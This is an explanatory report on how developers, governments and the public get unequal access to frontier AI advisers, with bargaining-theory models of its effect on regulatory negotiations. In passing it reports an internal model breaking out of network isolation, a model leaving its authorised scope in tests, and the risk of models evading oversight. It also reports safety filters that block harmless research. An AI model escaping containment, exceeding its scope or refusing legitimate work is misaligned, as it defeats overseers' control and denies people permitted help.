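# Unequal access to frontier AI strategic advisers among developers, governments and the public

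## What an AI strategic adviser is and who has access to the strongest ones

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that people use to analyse a situation, predict what others will do, compare options or prepare a negotiation, while making the decisions themselves. The strongest advisers are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models can consult them before anyone else. Governments get some of them early, mostly for testing. Charities, academics and most legislators wait until the models go on sale.

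Unequal access could matter in negotiations over regulation. Suppose a regulator proposes that outside auditors inspect every large AI developer twice a year, with full access to internal records. One developer would accept a single yearly audit and wants to choose the auditor. The two sides have six weeks to agree on a text. The developer's policy team uses a model that the company finished training in the spring and has not yet released. The regulator's team uses last year's model from the same company, on an ordinary subscription. The teams are otherwise well matched, with good lawyers on both sides.

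Both teams could use their advisers for the same tasks. Before a meeting, an adviser can forecast how the industry association, the minister and the press would react to a compromise, such as one scheduled audit and one unannounced visit. It can search the draft rule for weak points, such as a definition of "large developer" that a company could escape by moving a training run to a subsidiary. It can use speeches, past settlements and budget papers to estimate the other side's limits, including whether the regulator has enough inspectors for two audits a year or how long the developer can let the dispute continue before a product launch. It can draft and revise clauses. It can also help prepare arguments by playing the opposing negotiator, so the team finds its weak replies before the meeting. The people on each team still decide what to offer and what to sign.

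*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how tools for several of these jobs could work. A forecasting tool would turn a loose question into a few precise ones, look up how often comparable events have happened, search for recent information and return probabilities. A scenario planner would run through a situation hundreds of times in plain language, simulating each actor's decisions while a "game master" system determines their consequences. Another tool would list the probable incentives behind a reported statement or action. In February 2026, Forethought considered basic versions of the forecasting and scenario tools already feasible, and current forecasting systems comparable to strong human performers. Practitioners commonly use AI for simpler work. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role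 in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), between 60% and 69% of the foresight practitioners surveyed used it for early research such as scanning for trends and summarising data. The article urges them to also use it to challenge and test their own drafts.

### From training to public release

The developer in the example has an advantage because it can use its model before anyone else. While a model is in training, only the company's own researchers and engineers run it, mainly to measure progress and catch faults. Once the model is useful, the company can use it in its own business. This is called internal deployment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, defines the term in its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Google's engineers, for instance, have a coding assistant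 trained on proprietary data that outsiders cannot get, as Delaney and Acharya noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Models commonly spend months at this stage. Some of that time goes on safety testing, but Delaney and Acharya also point to a commercial motive, since a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors.

Staff inside the company may also get a different version from the one customers eventually buy. According to Apollo Research, the internal version may have weaker safety constraints and wider permissions to reach company resources. For a policy team, that could mean fewer refusals and an adviser that can read the company's own files. But the policy team may not have access to the model that the company's researchers use every day, because a company can give access to every employee or only to a few teams or executives.

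Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Still, the companies do not dispute it in the replies she quotes, and both have publicized mathematical results from models that the public cannot use. Some of the people involved imagine a compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models internal and sell narrower products for science, mathematics or business.

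Governments usually get access to models before release, as testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with developers voluntarily, evaluates models for national security risks. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, has a key role in the testing programme, and one of its top officials has said that it wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

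A developer may next give a model a limited release, making it available only to selected customers or partners, before a public release or in place of one. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic, which had taken its Mythos 5 model offline under a government directive, brought it back for what the company, quoted by O'Brien, called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a model aimed at security professionals and developers with demanding technical work, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*. Customers in a limited release can use the model on their own problems, which government testers often cannot. But companies and officials have chosen these customers largely for their part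 in computer security, so a consumer charity or the team writing an audit rule would not be an obvious candidate.

Once a model is publicly released, anyone who can pay may use it, including for strategy. The public version has safeguards (refusal training, filters and account checks) that limit what it will do. Developers aim these at dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but they sometimes block harmless work. A strategy researcher at Forethought, commenting on Cleo Nardo's LessWrong essay *Model access for third parties* (2026), wrote that Anthropic's public Fable model blocked their work "reasonably often" over about five days. This is one person's early experience with one model, but the work involved reviewing documents and thinking problems through, which are tasks a strategic adviser is meant to do.

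### Evaluation access and use access

News reports often say that a government or research group "has access" to an unreleased model. This can mean evaluation access, which is permission to test the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, or use access, which is permission to apply it to one's own work, including policy analysis and negotiation. Nardo makes the same distinction between studying models and using them, and is mostly concerned with use.

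In the audit rule example, suppose the developer lends its unreleased model to the regulator's technical laboratory for 30 days. The testers give it several hundred hacking problems, record how many it solves and write a report. A colleague who is drafting the audit rule asks to put the draft into the same model to find out how a company might evade it. If the agreement covers only testing, the colleague may not do this. The regulator knows more about the model than almost anyone outside the company, but its negotiators still prepare with last year's version.

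The two permissions also call for different technical arrangements. Testers want to see what a model can do without its safeguards, so the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give evaluation teams, where appropriate, the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, has stated that OpenAI gave it such access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to another comment under Nardo's essay. People who study models also benefit from being able to fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) and inspect their internal workings. A negotiator mainly needs enough computing time to run long tasks, a way to load confidential papers, and a model that stays available throughout the talks.

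Work on access has so far concentrated on testing. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a summer 2026 RUSI commentary, Louise Marie Hurel objects that the official labels "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political designations that stand in for technical ones. An outsider cannot tell from either label what the holder may do with the model.

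### The parties

A rule on audits would affect many more parties than the two in the room, and their access to the newest models varies. Developers have the most. Among public bodies, the executive branch has the next most, at least in the United States. Its security agencies test unreleased models, while its ordinary departments use commercial products. FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* describes one that the Department of Health and Human Services already uses, with policy interpretation and procurement support among its advertised tasks. The department has use access, but it gains no lead over anyone because the product is offered to federal, state and local governments generally.

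Legislatures write the statutes on which an audit rule would rest, but executive agencies handle the testing arrangements, so a legislator who wants to know what an unreleased model can do depends on briefings, testimony and the press. After Mills's article appeared, for example, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on fellow Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI laboratories and said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

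Regulators can have stronger legal powers but a more awkward relationship with developers. The EU's AI Office may demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. According to RUSI's commentary, companies are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. A developer has an understandable reason to hesitate before equipping a body it will have to negotiate with. The Office's powers also concern evaluation, and would not obviously entitle it to use a model to prepare its own negotiating position.

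Other countries' access to frontier models depends on the US government as well as on the companies that develop them, and even allied governments and firms can lose it suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer.

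Civil society includes charities, unions, universities, think tanks and the independent groups that test models. The testers get some early access, on terms that vary by model. According to a comment under Nardo's essay, for example, Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research. Most other organisations get a model when the public does. Members of the public may never take part in the talks, but the resulting rule affects them.

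The access gap is the difference between the AI help available to a developer's staff and the help available to others at the same time. How large is it? Does a better adviser change the terms on which a developer and a government settle, or does it mostly save the developer's staff time? If it does change the terms, which remedies work: early access for governments, sharing across branches and countries, advisers for public-interest groups, or earlier release to everyone?

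All of these questions are hard to answer because the quality of strategic advice is hard to verify when nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. If the regulator follows its adviser, holds out for two audits a year and gets them, it might have got them anyway, or it might have been able to get three. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, find the same problem in diplomacy, where it is worse because states deliberately misrepresent their preferences and people disagree about what counts as success. Even a long track record may not settle the matter. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, models a decision-maker and a rival adviser who each pick an option, round after round, while an observer sees only the result of the decision-maker's option. One of the two is better informed, and each wants the observer to pick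 it as the better informed. The observer applies a scoring rule, which assigns points to every combination of decision, advice and result and averages them over time. If both commit to their picks at the same moment, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed one in the long run. If one picks after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule does so in general, although one exists for choices between a safe and a risky option when the adviser goes first. Even when identification succeeds, the decision-maker picks options for their effect on the score, so with two options no such rule can guarantee more than half of the best attainable welfare, which picking at random would also achieve. An AI adviser is not a rival competing for office, so these theorems apply only loosely, but here too nobody sees the result of the option not taken. Pozniak and Sania would therefore check the steps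 by which a system reaches its advice, and break the work into bounded tasks that people recombine. In the audit case, a tester could plant loopholes in a draft and count how many the adviser finds, or score its forecasts of events that will resolve within weeks.

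## How the gap in access arises and how large it is

The regulator in the audit talks is behind because its model is older. But the developer could release its newest model and still keep an advantage by selling a filtered version or charging more than a public body can pay. *Model access for third parties* lists five sources of an access gap: non-release, deployment lag, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and elicitation. Nardo expected non-release to be the most severe and elicitation the least. The essay is mainly about AI safety researchers outside the companies, but the same five sources can limit a regulator or a charity that wants advice.

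### Five sources of the gap

Non-release means that a company uses a model itself and never sells it to the public, though it may supply a few partners such as the military. Its staff then have an adviser that outsiders cannot buy. Anthropic disclosed such a model, which it calls Model 2, in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself) and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, so it may have kept Model 2 for reasons other than danger. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is also fairly small, less than Mythos' lead over Opus 4.6. Staff do not necessarily get to use every model either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk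 Report* notes that the same disclosure covers a Model 1, roughly level with Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely even inside the company.

The best-known examples of unreleased models come from mathematics. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Developers also held back models before 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Delaney and Acharya pointed out that the company was holding back for months another model with gold-medal results in the world's leading mathematics competition. These examples are weak evidence of how well unreleased models give advice, which is far harder to check than a proof.

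In June 2026 Nardo estimated a chance of perhaps 10% that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. A commenter asked how companies would keep their revenue growing without better products. Nardo answered that they could rely on wider adoption of existing models, private demonstrations for investors or government money. Events so far support the commenter's doubt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models for sale within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But a company can sell a better model every few months and still reserve its best one for internal use.

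A deployment lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Nardo thinks these lags made little difference before Claude Mythos Preview, because each model was only slightly better than the last. Mythos Preview was a bigger step. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company gave an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026 and to a limited set of partners, for cybersecurity only, on 7 April, and decided against general release. On 28 May it released Claude Opus 4.8, which did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. A charity that bought Opus 4.8 that day had a less capable model than the one Anthropic's staff had been using for 93 days.

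Safeguards can give two groups different levels of help from the same model. Fable 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Mythos 5 but broader filters, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). The filters flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on this one's outputs) and building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Depending on the settings, Fable 5 then either refuses the request or passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, with a message telling the user about the switch. Anthropic reported that the filters limit Fable 5 to about Opus 4.8's performance in cybersecurity. Company insiders can get much more help. Anthropic made a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards, and companies often use such versions for their own research, according to *Internal Deployment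 Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

Negotiation is not a flagged subject, but the filters also block harmless work close to the subjects that are. The Forethought strategy researcher whom Fable blocked attributed some of the blocks to the biology filter and could not explain the rest. Someone else in the same discussion lost access to Fable mid-conversation after asking about a paper's claim that the human brain is "undertrained" by the standards of AI models. The filters could be a real nuisance for an official drafting an audit rule, who would have to ask about training runs, hacking tests and biological risks. Nardo had expected safeguards to matter little, partly because no outside safety researchers seemed to be complaining. Several then did so in comments under the essay. One user, however, ran about two million tokens (word fragments) of research on small models through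 Fable without being blocked.

The problem may be shrinking. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, is available to organisations that pass a verification programme in cybersecurity or life sciences, and to corporate customers through a security product. A legislature's research service would fit neither route very well.

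Even when outsiders can use the same model as insiders, cost and rate limits can keep them from running it as much. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. Suppose the regulator wants to simulate the audit talks 300 times, and each run reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000. One batch costs $1,080, of which $480 is for reading and $600 for writing. Running a new batch every working day for six weeks costs $32,400, and Anthropic's faster mode would double that. A ministry can afford this, but a small charity probably cannot. The developer pays only what its own chips cost to run, and it can give its own staff priority when chips are short.

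Nardo expected prices to rise because models use increasing amounts of computation and the chips have other profitable uses. The price of Fable has instead fallen, from $10 and $50 for the previous version, but a model that uses more tokens per job can cost more to run even at a lower price per token. Nardo was still fairly unconcerned about price as a source of unequal access, and thought philanthropists could pay for access if companies sold it without a markup.

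Elicitation means getting more ability out of a given model. A company's staff can train the model further on their own tasks, and some can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to internal files and other AI systems. Customers have fewer controls; for example, users of Fable 5.2 cannot turn its reasoning off or force it to use a particular tool. Staff also gain months of experience with a model before outsiders can start using it on release day. Anthropic reported that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model during this period.

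Nardo doubts that elicitation will matter much. Companies tune their models for coding and research, and an outsider who wants help with policy might gain little from the same tuning tools because the model is weaker there. The essay suggests that outsiders should write test tasks in their own fields for the companies to train on. The same weakness means that insiders' lead in strategic advice could be smaller than their lead in software, though it could grow quickly if a company trained a model on its own negotiating records. One commenter was optimistic for a different reason. They expected companies to build secure ways to fine-tune models so that they could depend less on trusting their employees, which would also make it easier to let outsiders fine-tune the models.

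### Release dates and lags in 2026

The table below gives the lags that can be calculated from public dates. A dash means the sources named in this section give no date.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First outside users | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February (staff use) | 7 April (cybersecurity partners) | None; Fable 5, a model of its class, on 9 June | 42 days to partners, 105 days to the public |
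| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | June (government-approved customers) | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (OpenAI discusses its risks) | 3 September (selected organisations) | Promised for the days after 3 September | At least 27 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August (Anthropic discloses it) | None | None planned | Open-ended |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September (press reports of its shelving) | None | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | At least 50 days to the successor |
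| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 October (OpenAI publishes its proofs) | None | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 49 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October (Google describes staff use) | The same week (selected cybersecurity experts) | 10 November | Less than a month |

Only the Mythos row starts from a known first day of staff use. The others start when the company or the press first mentioned the model, so the true lags are longer, perhaps by months. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) gives the starting date for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the rollout date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*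 (September 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) describes the mathematics model's manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* covers the early access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google's own teams had already run for days at a time on hard engineering problems.

Nardo guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The 105-day lag for Mythos is near the bottom of that range, but it slightly understates the public's disadvantage, because customers had Fable 5 for only three days before a government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. A release also doesn't close the gap for long. Sixty-six days after Fable 5 first went on sale, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were already using Model 2.

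The gap also depends on what a company does while the public waits. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A pause like this gives outsiders time to catch up, whereas delaying only the release lets the company's own staff move further ahead. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, therefore recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It tentatively argues that Mythos should have been released soon after training. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a release helps competitors speed up their own AI research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing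 early. It also argues that sharing a model with a few partners is no substitute, because most of the benefits come from full public release.

### From months to capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a lag of three months amounts to nearly 4 points, the 105 days of the Mythos case to a little over 4, and six months to about 7.5. Someone six months behind is therefore at about the same disadvantage, in points, as a user of OpenAI's o1 (142.3 in December 2024) facing a user of its GPT-5 (150 in August 2025).

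This figure is an average, but capability rises in steps as new models arrive. Anthropic judged that the gains of Mythos Preview were above its previous trend, so the gap in the spring of 2026 was probably wider than an estimate based on elapsed time alone. Model 2 was a smaller step. The index measures performance on tests, and nobody has worked out how large a difference in score is needed to negotiate better terms in an agreement.

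If progress stays steady, a fixed lag leaves outsiders the same number of points behind every year. Nardo is worried about acceleration, and measures the gap by uplift, which is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. If U(t) is the uplift from the best internal model at time t, and outsiders are δ months behind, insiders have an advantage of U(t) / U(t − δ). If uplift doubles every six months, a three-month lag gives insiders an advantage of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, which stays the same as long as the doubling time doesn't change. The same lag gives an advantage of 2 if the doubling time falls to three months, and 8 if it falls to one month.

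Nardo illustrates this with numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI will automate AI research. The ratios in the table below come from dividing those numbers by one another.

| Date and forecast stage | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders three months behind | Ratio | Outsiders six months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, AI automates coding | 2.8x | 2x (uncertain) | 1.4 | 1.5x (uncertain) | 1.9 |
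| February 2029, AI outperforms top experts | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 189 |

The original table does not define its lag columns, but they appear to give the outsiders' uplift, because the 84x for outsiders in May 2029 matches the insiders' figure for February, three months earlier. In this forecast, a three-month lag hardly matters in 2028, but a year later it leaves outsiders one-twentieth as productive as insiders, even though outsiders' own productivity has risen enormously over that year.

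These figures are forecasts about software research, not measurements of strategic advice, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders will mostly work in fields where AI helps less. Present-day figures are hard to compare with them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's statement that its staff experienced an average productivity uplift of 4x from Mythos Preview, which is already more than the 2.8x forecast for June 2028. But staff can experience a 4x uplift without the whole research programme speeding up as much, because the programme also has to wait for chips and experiments. Negotiations have delays too, since ministers need time to read a draft and meet one another however fast the adviser produces it, so the ratios for advice would probably be much smaller.

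### Why outsiders cannot measure the gap

Anyone can compare two public models by giving them the same test, but outsiders have far less evidence about an internal model. As Kwon and Casper explain, a released product generates user reports, press coverage, outside research and scrutiny from competitors, regardless of what the company discloses. With internal use, outsiders mostly know what the company tells them. They learned about Model 2 because Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic described the difference only as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. The company itself may not know the size of the gap very precisely. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer register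 improvements.

Independent testers see more. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their strongest internal models for a study published in 2026, the first on internal deployment risks to cover several companies. But this access was for studying risks, and outsiders often do not know what access testers have. A METR employee commented on Nardo's essay that METR had made no public statement about its access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. Nardo suggested that special access might be kept quiet because it attracts hackers and because other groups may start pestering the company for the same access. Another commenter thought it very bad for testers to bar themselves from raising the issue in public.

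The law could fill this gap in knowledge but so far does so only partly. Kwon and Casper found three regulatory gaps in the main 2025 rules for frontier AI: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress.

Many legal duties begin when a company deploys a model or places it on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover internal use. The congressional bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model used only internally.

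The rules are also designed for a stable product, but an internal model can change every week. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it never had to disclose any of them.

The last problem is a lack of information, which makes the others hard to fix. Under the congressional bill, officials could demand code, training data and model weights. But they would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a model used only internally.

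### What developers must disclose about internal use

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must review these assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally". Every quarter they send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law does not define "extensively", and the summaries do not include the underlying test data, so the state cannot check them independently. Developers must publish a more detailed report only when they release a model to others. New York's RAISE Act,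 in force from the start of 2027, is nearly identical, but it also makes large developers register with the state and allows only 72 hours for most incident reports.

Developers that sign the EU code of practice must assess serious risks over a model's whole life, including before release. When they put a model on the market, they must also give the AI Office a detailed report that describes how they have used the model and expect to use it, for instance to develop or evaluate other models. For a model that stays inside the company, according to Kwon and Casper, the Office mainly gets a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents. However, a recital of the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and Kwon and Casper think this would bring most working internal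 models under the Act. Developers might then have to submit the detailed report for these models too, but nobody has tested this reading of the recital.

*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that such laws may widen the access gap, because they require much more work before a release than before internal use. This is plausible in principle, but the essay doesn't estimate how long the paperwork takes. The long delays of 2026 had other causes, mainly government orders and worries about hacking.

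The larger problem for the audit talks is that all these rules are about severe risks such as catastrophes. The regulator could read every quarterly summary and still not know which AI the developer's negotiators are using.

Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose about their internal models and discuss how each kind of disclosure could disadvantage developers.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Costs and risks for the developer |
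|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on a few public tests; the share of internal computing that goes to internal models | Competitors learn about research plans and may speed up in response; the tests take computing power and care |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Competitors learn about working methods and new uses; regulators and the public may object |
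| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company has stress-tested them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or misaligned models learn about weak points; poor results embarrass the company |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; rules for staff; who has access | Weak rules embarrass the company; it may examine itself less closely, or point to a competitor with worse rules |

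Charnock and colleagues would address most of these drawbacks by having developers publish a short summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted testers in confidence. Developers would report after every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. The researchers did not estimate how much staff time this would take, but they expect the first report to take most of it. They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, though they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That view seems optimistic for a developer that is negotiating with the people who read its reports.

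Because the full list is long, the proposal singles out four items as bringing the most benefit for the least burden. One is how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public models, which addresses the access gap almost directly. The other three are safety controls, the monitoring of worrying behaviour and human review of changes to training. Who has access and what tasks the models do are on the full list but not among the four. The proposal also covers only models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluations and the upkeep of core infrastructure, so it would exclude a model that only the policy team used. The company would have to report on a model that the policy team shared with the researchers, but it could list only coding and research as the model's tasks unless someone asked specifically about lobbying and negotiation.

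## How better advice can change the terms of a bargain

A better adviser can save a negotiating team weeks of work without changing the agreement. Advice changes the terms only if it changes what a side could get without an agreement, how well it bargains over the gains from an agreement, or what it knows about its opponent. Economists and political scientists had models of all three long before AI advisers existed.

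### Dividing the gains from an agreement

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the negotiation fails. In the audit talks, failure might mean a year in court for the developer and a year without audits for the regulator. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for the settlement two such parties should reach: they pick the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs. The online chapter *Bargaining Theory* gives a version in which one side can be the stronger bargainer. With D and G for what the developer and the government get, and d and g for their disagreement payoffs, the parties maximise

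(D − d)^α × (G − g)^(1 − α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the developer's bargaining weight. If the agreement creates a surplus of S to divide, the product is largest when each side gets its disagreement payoff plus its weighted share of whatever remains:

D = d + α(S − d − g)

G = g + (1 − α)(S − d − g)

Suppose the surplus is 100 and the weights are equal. Without an agreement, the developer would get 20 and the government would get 30. An agreement adds 50 to that combined total, and each side gets half of the gain on top of its fallback, so the developer ends up with 45 and the government with 55.

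Suppose the developer's adviser finds a legal challenge that would delay any rule the regulator tried to impose, which raises the developer's fallback from 20 to 30. Only 40 points remain to share, and the split becomes 50 to 50, even though the developer never goes to court. With equal weights, a side's share rises by only half the increase in its fallback, because the increase also shrinks the remainder. Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Nash Product* gives a simpler example in which two people split one euro, and a fallback of 40 cents raises one person's share from 50 cents to 70. If the government's adviser also finds an existing power to order audits, which raises the government's fallback from 30 to 40, the split returns to 45 to 55.

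Advice could instead make the developer's team better at bargaining over the remaining 50 points. If the developer's bargaining weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, it gets 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50 points, and the split is again 50 to 50. Someone who saw only the signed agreement could not tell whether the developer had improved its fallback or its bargaining.

The weighted formula has practical uses. Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2022), for example, apply it to patent royalties in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty*. But the weight is the weaker part of the argument about advice. Nash's original version has no unequal weights. As Kibris (2008) points out in a survey of the field, its solution depends only on the possible payoffs and the disagreement point, so negotiating skill cannot change it. Raising α to represent a better adviser assumes that the adviser helps, without explaining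 how.

Patience is one possible explanation. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing a split, and both lose from delay. As the time between offers shrinks, the split approaches the one given by the weighted formula, with the larger weight going to the player who loses less by waiting. A weight of 0.6 for the developer would mean that the government's discount rate is 1.5 times the developer's. An adviser might find a way for the company to launch a product during the dispute, so that it would lose less by waiting, but the adviser can't make the company more patient by arguing well.

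### Finding the other side's limit

In Nash's model, both sides know all the payoffs, but real negotiators don't. One of the adviser's main jobs in the audit talks is therefore to estimate how much the other side would accept.

Suppose the regulator makes a single final proposal to place a burden of either 40 or 80 points on the developer. The regulator's payoff equals the burden if the developer accepts and 0 if it refuses. The developer accepts any burden up to its limit, which is equally likely to be 40 or 80. If the regulator has no information about which limit applies, its expected payoff is 40 with either proposal, because the developer always accepts a burden of 40 and accepts a burden of 80 half the time.

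Now give the regulator an adviser that reads the limit correctly with probability q, where q is at least one half. Half the time the adviser reports a limit of 40, and the regulator proposes 40 and gets it. The other half of the time the adviser reports 80, and the regulator proposes 80 and succeeds with probability q. Its expected payoff is

½ × 40 + ½ × 80q = 20 + 40q

The table below adds the developer's average gain, which is its limit minus the burden whenever it accepts.

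| Regulator's approach | Regulator's expected payoff | Developer's average gain | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always propose 40 | 40 | 20 | 0% |
| Follow an adviser with q = 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Follow an adviser with q = 0.6 | 44 | 8 | 20% |
| Follow an adviser with q = 0.75 | 50 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Follow an adviser with q = 0.9 | 56 | 2 | 5% |
| Follow an adviser with q = 1 | 60 | 0 | 0% |

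A regulator whose adviser is right three times in four gets 10 points more on average than a cautious regulator that always proposes 40, and the developer gets 15 less. The other 5 points are lost when talks fail because the regulator demands 80 from a developer that can bear only 40. With a perfect adviser, talks never fail, and the regulator takes all 20 points that the developer would have kept against the cautious regulator.

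The developer can use its own adviser to hide its limit. The adviser could search the company's public statements for clues, such as a launch date in an investor presentation, and suggest what to leave vague in future. If this lowers q from 0.75 to 0.6, the regulator loses 6 points. Planting misleading clues would do more damage. If the regulator trusts an adviser that is right only 30% of the time, it can expect 32 points, 8 fewer than if it had never asked. Since the regulator's adviser is used to raise q and the developer's to lower it, the result depends heavily on which adviser is better, and the regulator could get a worse result even while its own adviser improves.

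### What a regulator can learn by asking

The regulator could also ask the developer for the information it needs. The developer knows far more about its own systems, but it wants a lighter rule, so the regulator has reason to doubt its answers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an expert with a stake in a decision can credibly communicate. In the model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

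For example, suppose a useful audit needs between 0 and 100 days of inspectors' time, with every number equally likely, and only the developer knows the right one. The regulator wants to order exactly that number of days, while the developer wants 10 fewer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred number. If the regulator believed any exact figure the developer reported, the developer would understate the number by 10. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would understate by more, and the reports would soon be useless to the regulator.

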